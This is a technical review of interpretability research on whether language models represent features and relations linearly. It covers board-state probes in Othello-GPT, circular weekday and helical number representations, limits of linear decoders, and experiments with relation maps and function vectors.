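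The linear colour probes got as many as three quarters of the squares right, but this accuracy is no evidence that the model keeps track of the colours. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gave a linear decoder only the record of who had placed a disc where, leaving out any later flips. The decoder correctly classified 76% of squares as black, white or empty, which is at least as good as the original probes.

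The choice of variable can thus make a linear representation look nonlinear. However, a researcher who may relabel the feature after every failure can defend the linear representation hypothesis indefinitely. In Othello, there was a good independent reason for the new labels, because the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, and the rule is the same for both colours. Some other features need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle.

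### Accessible, computed and used

Being able to read information linearly at layer 5 is little evidence of how layers 1 to 5 produced it. In the toy model, a linear decoder can read XOR perfectly after a block that had to compute it nonlinearly. Othello-GPT is a real example. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the linear decoder given only where players placed their discs gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe on the hidden states gets 99%. Closing that gap requires working out which discs each move turned over. Whether a move turns over a disc depends on the surrounding discs, and therefore on earlier moves, so the effects of separate moves do not simply add up. The model's layers computed a nonlinear function of the moves and represented the result in a form that a linear probe can read.

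Models may store features linearly because each later block reads the residual stream through a matrix, so it can pick out and combine such features in a single step. But a model does not necessarily use a feature just because it is stored linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh et al., 2023) compares the first layers of smaller versions of Othello-GPT. Linear probes read the board about equally well from the models with one, four and eight layers. The one-layer model played legal moves about 95% of the time but did not use this information causally when choosing a move, whereas a model with four layers and one attention head did.

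Only an intervention can distinguish these cases. Nanda and colleagues added vectors to the full model's hidden states to change the board represented there, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model also kept a second copy of the board. The researchers removed the two directions that a probe uses for a square and then trained a new linear probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the level of guessing. The model therefore has no other linear copy of the board at that layer, though this test could have missed a nonlinear one.

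Belrose and colleagues ran a similar check on the tuned lens. They searched for the directions that most influence the lens's output, then replaced each hidden state's component along one of these directions with its average value and ran the rest of the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. They found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses, but the lens may still use it differently, as when it outputs the answer too early.

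In Sonnet 4.5, most of what distinguishes a concept in the hidden states seems to play no direct part in naming it. Gurnee and colleagues recorded a vector for each of many concepts and split it in two. The first part was a combination of at most 16 J-lens directions and contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. The second part contained the rest. They then had the model think of a concept, such as a sport, and swapped one part of its vector for the same part of another concept's vector before the model named it. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped only the first part, and in 5% when they swapped only the second. A probe trained on the whole vector could succeed by using information from the second part alone.

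A failed reading also doesn't prove that the model lacks the representation. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 predict the next word of a passage set in the past. It predicted a word in the right tense, so it must have represented the tense somehow, but "past" never appeared in the J-lens. "Past" did appear when they asked the model when the events in the same passage took place.

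## Looking for information that a single direction misses

A linear probe can miss information that a model holds and uses. The model may represent a feature in several dimensions, as when it arranges the days of the week in a circle, or it may pack so many features into one hidden state that a linear decoder cannot separate them. Linear methods can still find the best-studied curved arrangements with a matrix, because these arrangements lie in subspaces of two to nine dimensions. They mainly rule out the assumption that every feature has a single direction.

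### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues argue that the question "Is the linear representation hypothesis true?" cannot be answered as it stands. Counterexamples refute only the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, because the weak form claims only that some are. Favourable examples don't establish a general law either. Evidence about gender in word pairs such as "king" and "queen" is of little use for understanding gender bias in sentences about nurses, and evidence about one model may not hold for the next. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B relate countries to their capitals linearly, but not companies to their chief executives, probably because the names of companies and their executives occur together less often in the training text.

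Lee and colleagues therefore propose that every claim name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, along with an error measure and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature y linearly at that layer if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average over the dataset of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where h(x) is the hidden state for the text x. That the model also uses this representation is a separate claim, which requires an intervention. "Weekdays are linear" might then become "in layer 8 of Mistral 7B, on sentences that mention one weekday, an affine map identifies the day with at most 1% errors". The definition leaves open what form y takes, and for weekdays the answer depends on that choice.

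### Seven days on a circle

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at the angle 2πk/7 on a circle of radius 1:

p(k) = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

Each day is then 0.87 from the next, including Sunday from Monday. No single direction reproduces this cyclic order. If the reading along a direction rose by the same amount c from each day to the next, seven steps would raise it by 7c. But the seventh step leads back to Monday, so c must be 0. Actual directions interleave days from the two halves of the week. Along a direction 10 degrees from Monday's, for example, the days come in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Readings along two perpendicular directions are enough to recover each day's angle, and therefore the order.

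Ordinary probes would not reveal the circle. The inner product of p(k) with Tuesday's vector is 1 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 identifies Tuesday without error. Seven such probes, one for each day, identify every day. The weekday is linearly represented if y is one of seven classes or the pair of coordinates, but not if y is the number k, because the best affine map explains only 66% of the variance in k.

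Adding a fixed number of days is a linear operation on the circle. Two days correspond to a rotation by 4π/7, which is multiplication by the matrix with rows (cos 4π/7, −sin 4π/7) and (sin 4π/7, cos 4π/7). It takes Monday to Wednesday and Sunday to Tuesday. The task becomes nonlinear when the number of days also comes from the text. With α for the angle of the day and β for the angle of the number,

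cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β.

Every term multiplies a quantity that depends on the day by one that depends on the number. An affine map f of the two sets of coordinates cannot compute such products, for the same reason it cannot compute XOR. Any such map satisfies f(Monday, 0) + f(Thursday, 3) = f(Monday, 3) + f(Thursday, 0). But the correct answers on the left are Monday and Sunday, whose vectors add to (1.62, −0.78), while those on the right are both Thursday, whose vectors add to (−1.80, 0.87).

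### Circles in trained models

Two unrelated one-dimensional features span a plane, so finding a plane in a model is not enough to show that the model has a two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or that never occur together, like breeds of dog. A circle meets this condition because each coordinate restricts the other to at most two values.

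They searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises using many vectors at once, so the dictionary tends to cover a circle with many similar vectors instead of two perpendicular ones. The researchers grouped similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and scored the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century, whose groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. The researchers found few other interpretable examples, and could not tell whether the models contain few such features or the method missed them.

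To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 weekday questions and 143 month questions. GPT-2 has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions, about what guessing would give.

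For Mistral and Llama, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the hidden state to the circle. They then moved the state to the point for a different day and replaced the part of the state outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as swapping in the entire hidden state from a prompt about the other day. When they moved the state to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mostly on the angle. The plane therefore contains the information about the day that later layers need, but the experiment does not show that those layers perform a rotation.

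### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have both a size and a last digit that repeats every ten steps. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models combine the two in a generalised helix,

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix that they fitted by linear regression. The term a forms a line, and each period T adds a circle. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

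To test the formula, they ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number a′, replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's value for a, and measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for a. The table compares the helix with other replacements, each at its best layer.

| Task | Actual hidden state for a | Helix | Nine principal components | Polynomial with nine terms |
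|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition and subtraction, the nine functions in the helix formula preserve more of what the model uses than the first nine principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result. For multiplication and division, the principal components preserve more, so the representation has further structure that the helix leaves out.

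Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by rotation, as on a clock face. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of a and b to the last position. The feed-forward blocks of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later blocks convert it into the answer.

Evidence from larger models is thinner. Lee and colleagues list a spiral arrangement of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B, which Lei and Cooper reported in 2025. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how a model decides where to break a line of text, and found that it manipulates a curved manifold that holds the count of characters. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, or its equivalent in more dimensions.)

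### Models do not always compute along the curve

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model arranges months in a circle, but it does not move around that circle to find the answer. The researchers located the sum by training a small subspace so that swapping its contents between two prompts would change the answer in a predicted way. When they transferred the contents from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they transferred the contents from a month question to an addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60% of cases. This worked even for month questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March. The model combines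 its inputs in layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that position until layers 22 to 25.

The addition itself uses circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 that suit decimal numbers. The formulas for cos(α + β) and sin(α + β) still apply, with a period of 10 in place of 7. Only 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2% of the feed-forward block, perform most of the addition. Accuracy on addition fell from 95% to 24% without them, and was 86% when they were the only units left in the block. Each unit multiplies two functions of the hidden state. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, one factor reads the starting point and the other reads the number to add in about 17 of the 28 units. Feucht and colleagues suspect that this is how the model combines the two inputs.

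For comparing numbers, a single direction per number is enough. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The hidden states for the numbers formed a curve, but changing the position along one direction was enough to change the model's choice. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the position of the second, where the residual stream holds

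v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂).

Here v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ are nonlinear functions of the numbers y₁ and y₂. On this plane, a straight line separates cases where the first number is larger from the rest. The model nevertheless compares the numbers using nonlinear units. Some of these units compare them only within a limited range, and units in the next layer combine the results.

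Comparing numbers depends on their size, which a line can represent, whereas the last digit of a sum depends on a quantity that repeats as the numbers increase. A probe that finds one direction for numbers may therefore explain how a model compares them but miss most of the information required for addition. A claim that a model uses a feature should name the task as well as the model, layer, feature and dataset.

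### Between Monday and Tuesday

Drawing a circle through the seven days of the week suggests that the points between the days also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but the largest shift for any clock time was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

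The model does not seem to use these shifts to represent the time of day. Moving the state halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a direction outside the weekday plane made the prediction up to 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the state towards the centre along the line for one of the days, so they did not fill the gaps around the circle either. When Gupta and colleagues moved the state around the circle at layer 2 in equal steps, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. They conclude that the model has seven discrete states, each with a spoke running outwards from the centre. Weekdays are discrete to begin with, so colours or temperatures may behave differently. For weekdays,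 the result brings the circular description closer to the ordinary linear one, in which the direction represents the day and the length represents how strongly the text supports it.

### Too many directions for a linear decoder

Even if every feature has its own direction, a linear decoder can fail because the features interfere with one another. Suppose the hidden state is z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, with feature values z and directions a. A decoder that reads feature i with the vector bᵢ returns

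zᵢ⟨bᵢ, aᵢ⟩ + sum over j ≠ i of zⱼ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the angle brackets denote an inner product and the sum is interference. Garg and colleagues asked how many coordinates d a hidden state needs if at most k of the m features are active at once, their values lie between −1 and 1, and the decoder must recover each value to within ε.

| Decoder | Order of d that is enough | Order of d that is necessary |
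|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | k·log(m/k) | |
| Linear | k²·log m | (k²/log k)·log(m/k) |

The nonlinear bound comes from earlier work on compressed sensing. The decoder in that work finds the feature values with the smallest total size that reproduce the hidden state, and this recovers the original values exactly.

A linear decoder can read each feature along its own direction, with the directions chosen as random unit vectors. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k, then k active features together cause an error below ε. Random directions are this close to perpendicular once d is on the order of k²·log m/ε². The lower bound holds because, in too few dimensions, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Some feature therefore receives this much interference from at least 2k others. At least k of these effects have the same sign,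 so together they exceed ε.

With a million features, ten of them active, and ε = 0.5, the formula in the proof gives about 23,000 coordinates, which is sufficient but not the minimum. Mistral 7B has 4,096. Raising the number of active features from 10 to 100 multiplies the formula's result by 100, while the nonlinear bound grows only eightfold. Raising the number of stored features from a million to a billion multiplies the formula's result by 1.5. The guarantee also covers the worst combination of features. In a typical text, interference with opposite signs partly cancels, so a probe may be accurate on average in far fewer dimensions.

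Adding a bias and a ReLU after the linear reading does not help much. Garg and colleagues proved that the same lower bound holds for deciding whether a feature is present, whatever the threshold. If the reading is higher for some text without the feature than for some text with it, an increasing activation function cannot reverse that order. The same limit applies to a single unit in the next feed-forward block, but it may not apply to decoders with more layers.

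### Small subspaces and tangent spaces

The best argument for linear methods, despite the circles and helices, is that these shapes lie in small linear subspaces. Engels and colleagues agree, and call their circles linear in that sense. They replace each direction in the hypothesis with a small matrix Vᵢ, so the hidden state is a sum of terms Vᵢfᵢ, where fᵢ has a few coordinates instead of one. A linear map with two outputs can extract the weekday circle, and one with nine outputs can extract the helix.

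This defence is meaningful only if the subspace is small, because without a limit on the dimension the claim would be true of any representation. Nine functions preserve most of what GPT-J needs for addition, which is informative because the hidden states for 100 numbers can span up to 99 dimensions.

Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that a network stored the positions of tokens in concentric shells, like the layers of an onion. On ideal concentric shells, opposite points average to the centre whichever shell they lie on, so no affine map can separate the shells, however many outputs it has. The network was a GRU, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a single state. The result is therefore evidence against a hypothesis about all neural networks, but it only suggests that Transformers might also store information this way.

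In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) write a hidden state as a sum of ordinary features and points on curved sets, where each ordinary feature is a positive number times a fixed direction. They call this the weak linear representation hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues use "the weak form" to mean something else.

The two kinds of term behave differently when projected onto the tangent space, which consists of the directions in which a point can move while staying in the set. If a feature such as sentiment becomes stronger, the state moves along that feature's direction, so the projection keeps the whole term. A point on a circle around the origin can only move at right angles to its own vector, so the projection removes the circular term. At the angle θ, the tangent (−sin θ, cos θ) has an inner product of zero with the point's vector (cos θ, sin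 θ). One can therefore separate the two parts approximately without knowing the features in advance.

Mackey and colleagues tested the method on a small network that they trained to add numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight other numbers. When they kept only the tangent part of the hidden states, the network still reproduced the list, but its sums were no better than guesses. Keeping only the rest preserved the addition but badly damaged the reproduction of the list.

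They applied the Jacobian lens to each part in three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better readings than the full state on five of six sets of prompts and matched it on the sixth. On arithmetic, the non-tangent part did better than the full state in OLMo 2 7B, but in Llama 3.2 3B either part alone did worse than the full state. These results suggest that directions contain most of what the lens can read, except on arithmetic. But the lens is a linear decoder, so it may not detect what the non-tangent part contains.

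The projection also depends on the choice of origin and on whether the curve's radius varies. If a weekday's distance from the centre changes with the model's confidence, the state can move along its own vector, and the method classifies the weekday as linear. The method is therefore more useful for finding information that a linear decoder might miss than for determining whether a feature has one dimension or two.

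### Signs of a missed feature

Steering that works on some inputs and backfires on others is one sign that a single direction may be missing information. Researchers usually compute a steering vector as the average difference between hidden states with and without some behaviour, then add it to the residual stream to produce that behaviour. On the weekday circle, the steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so the average vector for "one day later" is zero. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Friday gives a point at 165 degrees, close to Thursday's 154, so it moves the day backwards. A rotation would work for all seven days.

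*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined steering on 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of an AI assistant. Earlier work had shown that steering Llama 2 7B Chat succeeds on some of these sets and fails on others. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Both conditions can be checked before steering. Training on prompts of different styles produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered with similar success.

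Braun suggests that steering fails where a single direction approximates a nonlinear representation poorly. The weekday example shows how this can happen, but the correlations do not establish that it does. Noisy examples or a dataset that mixes several behaviours would also lower the agreement between differences. Steering may also fail for a reason unrelated to curvature. Garg and colleagues showed that the best vector for reading a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that represents it, so someone who steers with the weights of an accurate probe may be pushing the state in the wrong direction.

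Another hint is that a sparse autoencoder produces many similar dictionary vectors for what seems to be one concept. In the small network that Mackey and colleagues trained, 22 of 28 dictionary vectors covered the surface formed by the two circles for modular addition, and only six were for the eight numbers on the list. Plotting the hidden states for such a group can reveal the shape. Engels and colleagues usually found the circle in the second and third principal components, because the first reflected how strongly the concept was present.

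A nonlinear probe that clearly outperforms a linear one may also have found information that the linear probe misses. Lee and colleagues recount that White and colleagues recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately with a nonlinear probe than with comparable linear ones. It is worth trying other labels before concluding that the representation is curved, since changing the labels was enough to let a linear probe recover the board in Othello-GPT. A flexible probe can also learn the task itself, as can a nonlinear alignment map. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend training the same probe on a control task, to separate what the hidden states contain from what the probe can learn on its own.

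## Testing whether a task is carried out by a linear map

Whether a linear map can carry out a task depends on the task and on the kind of map. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, one affine map per relation reproduces most of the model's answers for about half of 47 relations, such as country to capital, but almost none of its answers for the relation between companies and their chief executives. The simplest candidate, a fixed offset, does worse and cannot work at all for antonyms. When a prompt uses examples to specify the task, a single vector can often replace them. The model's later layers must then carry out the task, and for some tasks they cannot do so linearly.

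### Adding a fixed vector

Word2vec's gender vector, v = woman − man, defines an offset, f(x) = x + v. The offset is useful only if the same v also fits other pairs, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one called BATS.

One can rule out an offset for antonyms without measuring anything, by an argument that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) give in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. If hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, then hot + 2v = hot, so v is zero and the two words have the same vector. Accepting the nearest word instead of an exact match does not help. With d = cold − hot, the point hot + v is nearer to "cold" than to "hot" only if v·d > ‖d‖²/2, while cold + v is nearer to "hot" than to "cold" only if v·d < −‖d‖²/2, and these conditions cannot both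 hold.

An affine map can compute antonyms by reflection. Suppose the first coordinate of a word vector gives the topic and the second gives the end of the scale:

| Word | Vector | After adding (0, −2) | After reversing the sign of the second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (3, 1) | (3, −1), cold | (3, −1), cold |
| cold | (3, −1) | (3, −3), no word | (3, 1), hot |
| rich | (5, 1) | (5, −1), poor | (5, −1), poor |
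| poor | (5, −1) | (5, −3), no word | (5, 1), rich |

Multiplying by a fixed matrix reverses the sign, and the same matrix works for both pairs because the layout keeps topic and polarity separate. Whether or not a real model arranges its words this way, the failure of an offset is not evidence that a task is nonlinear.

### Decoding a relation with one matrix

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested affine maps on relations between a subject and an object. In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the subject in some middle layer, and let o be the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the next word. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the layers in between compute a function o = F(s). Near a particular subject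 s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J·(s − s₀),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Hernandez and colleagues averaged this approximation over eight subjects of the same relation:

W = average of Jᵢ, b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

The prediction for a new subject is βWs + b, where β is a single number for the whole model. If F were exactly affine, β would be 1. Setting β to 2.25 for GPT-J raised the average share of matching predictions from 43% to 59%. In four relations where the change in output from one subject to another was measured, it was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as the average Jacobian implied. The map therefore captures the direction of the output's change better than its size.

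They scored each map in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. Causality tests the map in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final state o′ from a prompt about the guitarist Cat Stevens and computed

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o).

They then added Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis and counted the edit as a success if the model's top prediction became "guitar". In practice they used an approximate inverse of W that ignores the directions in which W has little effect, because a full inverse would amplify the noise in those directions. Both scores cover only facts the model completes correctly on its own, and only the first token of each answer.

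| Relation in GPT-J | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% | 96–97% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% | 92–94% |
| Person to sport | 78–81% | 90% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% | 55–58% |

The ranges are for different wordings of the prompt. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same answer as the model for a majority of subjects. An offset estimated from the same eight examples did worse in all four categories of relation (factual, commonsense, linguistic and bias). No method scored above 6% on the relation between a company and its chief executive, although GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies. The relations with the worst results were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues infer that the model decodes these relations nonlinearly. That is plausible, but eight examples are few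 for estimating a matrix with 16 million entries, and a better-fitted matrix might do somewhat better.

The successes concern only the second half of the process, from a middle layer onward. The same method was much less faithful when applied to the subject's embedding. The early layers must add facts about Miles Davis to the hidden state before a matrix can read out his instrument.

The maps can also recover facts that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that contained the same false sentence twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", followed by the start of that sentence. The model's top prediction was the true answer in 2% of cases, while the relation's map, applied to the last mention of the subject, gave the true answer in 54%.

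### What the scores measure

Only the first token of the answer counts, so a map can score well without computing the relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because "tallest" and "tall" often begin with the same token. The score in the best row of the table above may therefore come largely from copying. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that, for the relation between people and their universities, the model's answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that ignored the person could score 59%.

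Christ and colleagues also found that maps for related tasks are interchangeable. Their maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a personality trait and a university degree scored about 65% on one another's subjects. The maps for antonyms of adjectives and of nouns also worked on each other's words, so a matrix can handle at least part of a task that an offset cannot. They conclude that such a map extracts a general property, such as gender or country, rather than one specific relation. This explains why they could compress 47 maps with 788 million numbers into a shared structure with fewer than a million. On a larger set of 79 relations, though, the compressed maps averaged only 42% on subjects not used in training, compared with 30% for always giving the most common answer.

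Arithmetic gave much better results. After training on operations such as "plus 6" and "times 9", the shared structure produced maps for other operations with an average accuracy of 96%. This fits the finding that models represent numbers partly on circles, where adding a fixed amount is a rotation.

### Why some relations pass and others fail

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B and found the same spread, from 87.5% for capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers. They then tried to predict the scores without using the relations. For each type of subject, such as countries, they averaged Jacobians over prompts of the form "France is known for". They applied the averaged Jacobian to each subject's hidden state and checked how highly it ranked the answer the model would give when asked about a relation. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 (rank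 correlation). So a relation tends to look linear when its answer is already prominent in the subject's hidden state. The number of possible answers also matters. The gender of a first name scored higher than predicted because it has only two possible answers, while fathers and mothers scored lower.

Training data may determine which answers become prominent. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations occurred together in the training text. They measured causality at eight points in the training of two OLMo models. Causality correlated more strongly with joint occurrences (0.82) than with the frequency of the subjects (0.66) or the objects (0.59) alone. It was consistently above 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for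 OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. It made no difference whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training. The study did not change the training data, so it cannot rule out that frequent relations are also simpler in some other way.

Constellations are an exception. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. Stars and their constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. The model evidently knows many of these facts without storing them in a form that can be extracted with a single matrix. A researcher who relied on linear maps would underestimate the model's knowledge most for rare facts.

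### Replacing the examples with a vector

Each relation map describes a single task, with the prompt held fixed. Other experiments examine how the prompt selects the task. Given "hot → cold, up → down, dark →", a model can infer from the examples that the task is to produce the opposite, an ability known as in-context learning. Two groups independently found that a single vector can replace the examples.

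Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took the hidden state at the last arrow in a middle layer. They put an unrelated word in place of the real query to keep the query out of this vector. They then gave the model only a new query and an arrow, and overwrote the arrow's hidden state with the stored vector. On 18 tasks, several models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples. Without the examples or the vector, they kept only 10% to 20%.

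Todd and colleagues built their function vectors from attention heads. They recorded each head's average output at the end of prompts that demonstrated a task. Then they ran the model on prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its recorded average, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads with the largest average effect over all tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task, and they added it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model.

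| Model | Query alone | Query with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These are averages over six tasks and include only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After 'When I think of the word "x", it usually means', GPT-J produced the antonym of x in 0.3% of cases without the antonym vector and in 67.7% with it. The vector for translating English words into French sometimes made the model continue the whole sentence in French.

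### Does the vector do the task or select it?

Adding a function vector is a linear operation, but Todd and colleagues argue that the vector is more than a word-vector offset. Their antonym vector works in both directions, which an offset cannot do. A function vector also contains more than a list of likely answers. Decoded with the logit lens, the vector for capitals gives "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". But when the researchers built new vectors that matched only the 100 most likely tokens, accuracy fell from 83% to 58% for capitals and from 48% to 5% for antonyms.

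The third reason is that the vectors have almost no effect when added in late layers. If a function vector were only an offset to the output, the residual stream would carry it there from any layer, so its effect must depend on the layers that follow. This does not yet show that those layers act nonlinearly, since a chain of linear layers could also turn the vector into one that has this effect.

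Two of the tasks that Hendel and colleagues used, returning the first item of a list and returning the last, allow a stronger argument. If the computation from the vector's layer to the final scores were affine, replacing the "last" vector with the "first" vector would change each letter's score by the same amount for every list. But the change must favour "a" over "c" for the list "a, b, c", and "c" over "a" for the list "c, b, a". No fixed change can do both, so a model that performs both tasks using these vectors must combine the vector and the list nonlinearly. Attention could do this if the vector affected which position the model attends to.

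In one experiment, Hendel and colleagues gave LLaMA 7B examples of returning the last item but inserted the vector for returning the first item. The model returned the first item 78% of the time. When given examples of the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, it produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The vector largely overrides the examples, even when the later layers can attend to them.

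### Tasks that one vector cannot specify

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single example that blends all the examples in the prompt. In the simplified Transformers they analyse, one example x → y yields a matrix of rank one, which maps every input onto a single line. If such a matrix swaps x and y, both must lie on that line, so y = cx. Swapping back requires c² = 1, so y must equal x or −x. They therefore predict that task vectors can copy a word or reverse it, but cannot handle other swaps, such as swapping uppercase and lowercase letters.

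They tested this on Llama 7B with prompts of ten examples. In the table, "both ways" means that the input can be of either kind and the model has to return the other kind.

| Pair | Vector, one way | Vector, other way | Vector, both ways | Examples, both ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 91% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| English and French | 84% | 70% | 35% | 54% |
| Singular and plural | 78% | 89% | 51% | 76% |
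| Antonyms | | | 73% | 83% |

The results match the prediction. With letters, the vector usually led to the right letter but not reliably to the right case. The explanation is less convincing, because a rank-one matrix also could not translate different words into different French words, yet the vector did so 84% of the time. Real models must therefore do more with a task vector than the simplified ones do. The failures also don't show that swapping is inherently nonlinear, since a reflection is linear and could swap capital and small letters just as it swaps "hot" and "cold".

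### Magic vectors and vector programs

Chollet contrasts word2vec's "magic vectors" with vector programs but leaves out the affine maps in between. Affine maps can do things that adding a fixed vector cannot, and they approximate many of the relations tested so far. Calling the computation "arbitrarily complex" is an exaggeration when the task is naming a capital or a sport, at least once the early layers have processed the subject.

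The evidence better supports Chollet's idea that part of a prompt acts as a "program key". Function vectors work across contexts and specify a task without containing the answer, which the rest of the model computes. Some can be combined by addition and subtraction. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the vector for naming the capital of the first country and subtracted the one for copying the first item. The resulting vector made GPT-J name the capital of the last country with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when it had ten examples. The same method achieved only 7% for the antonym of the last word, compared with 25% with examples.

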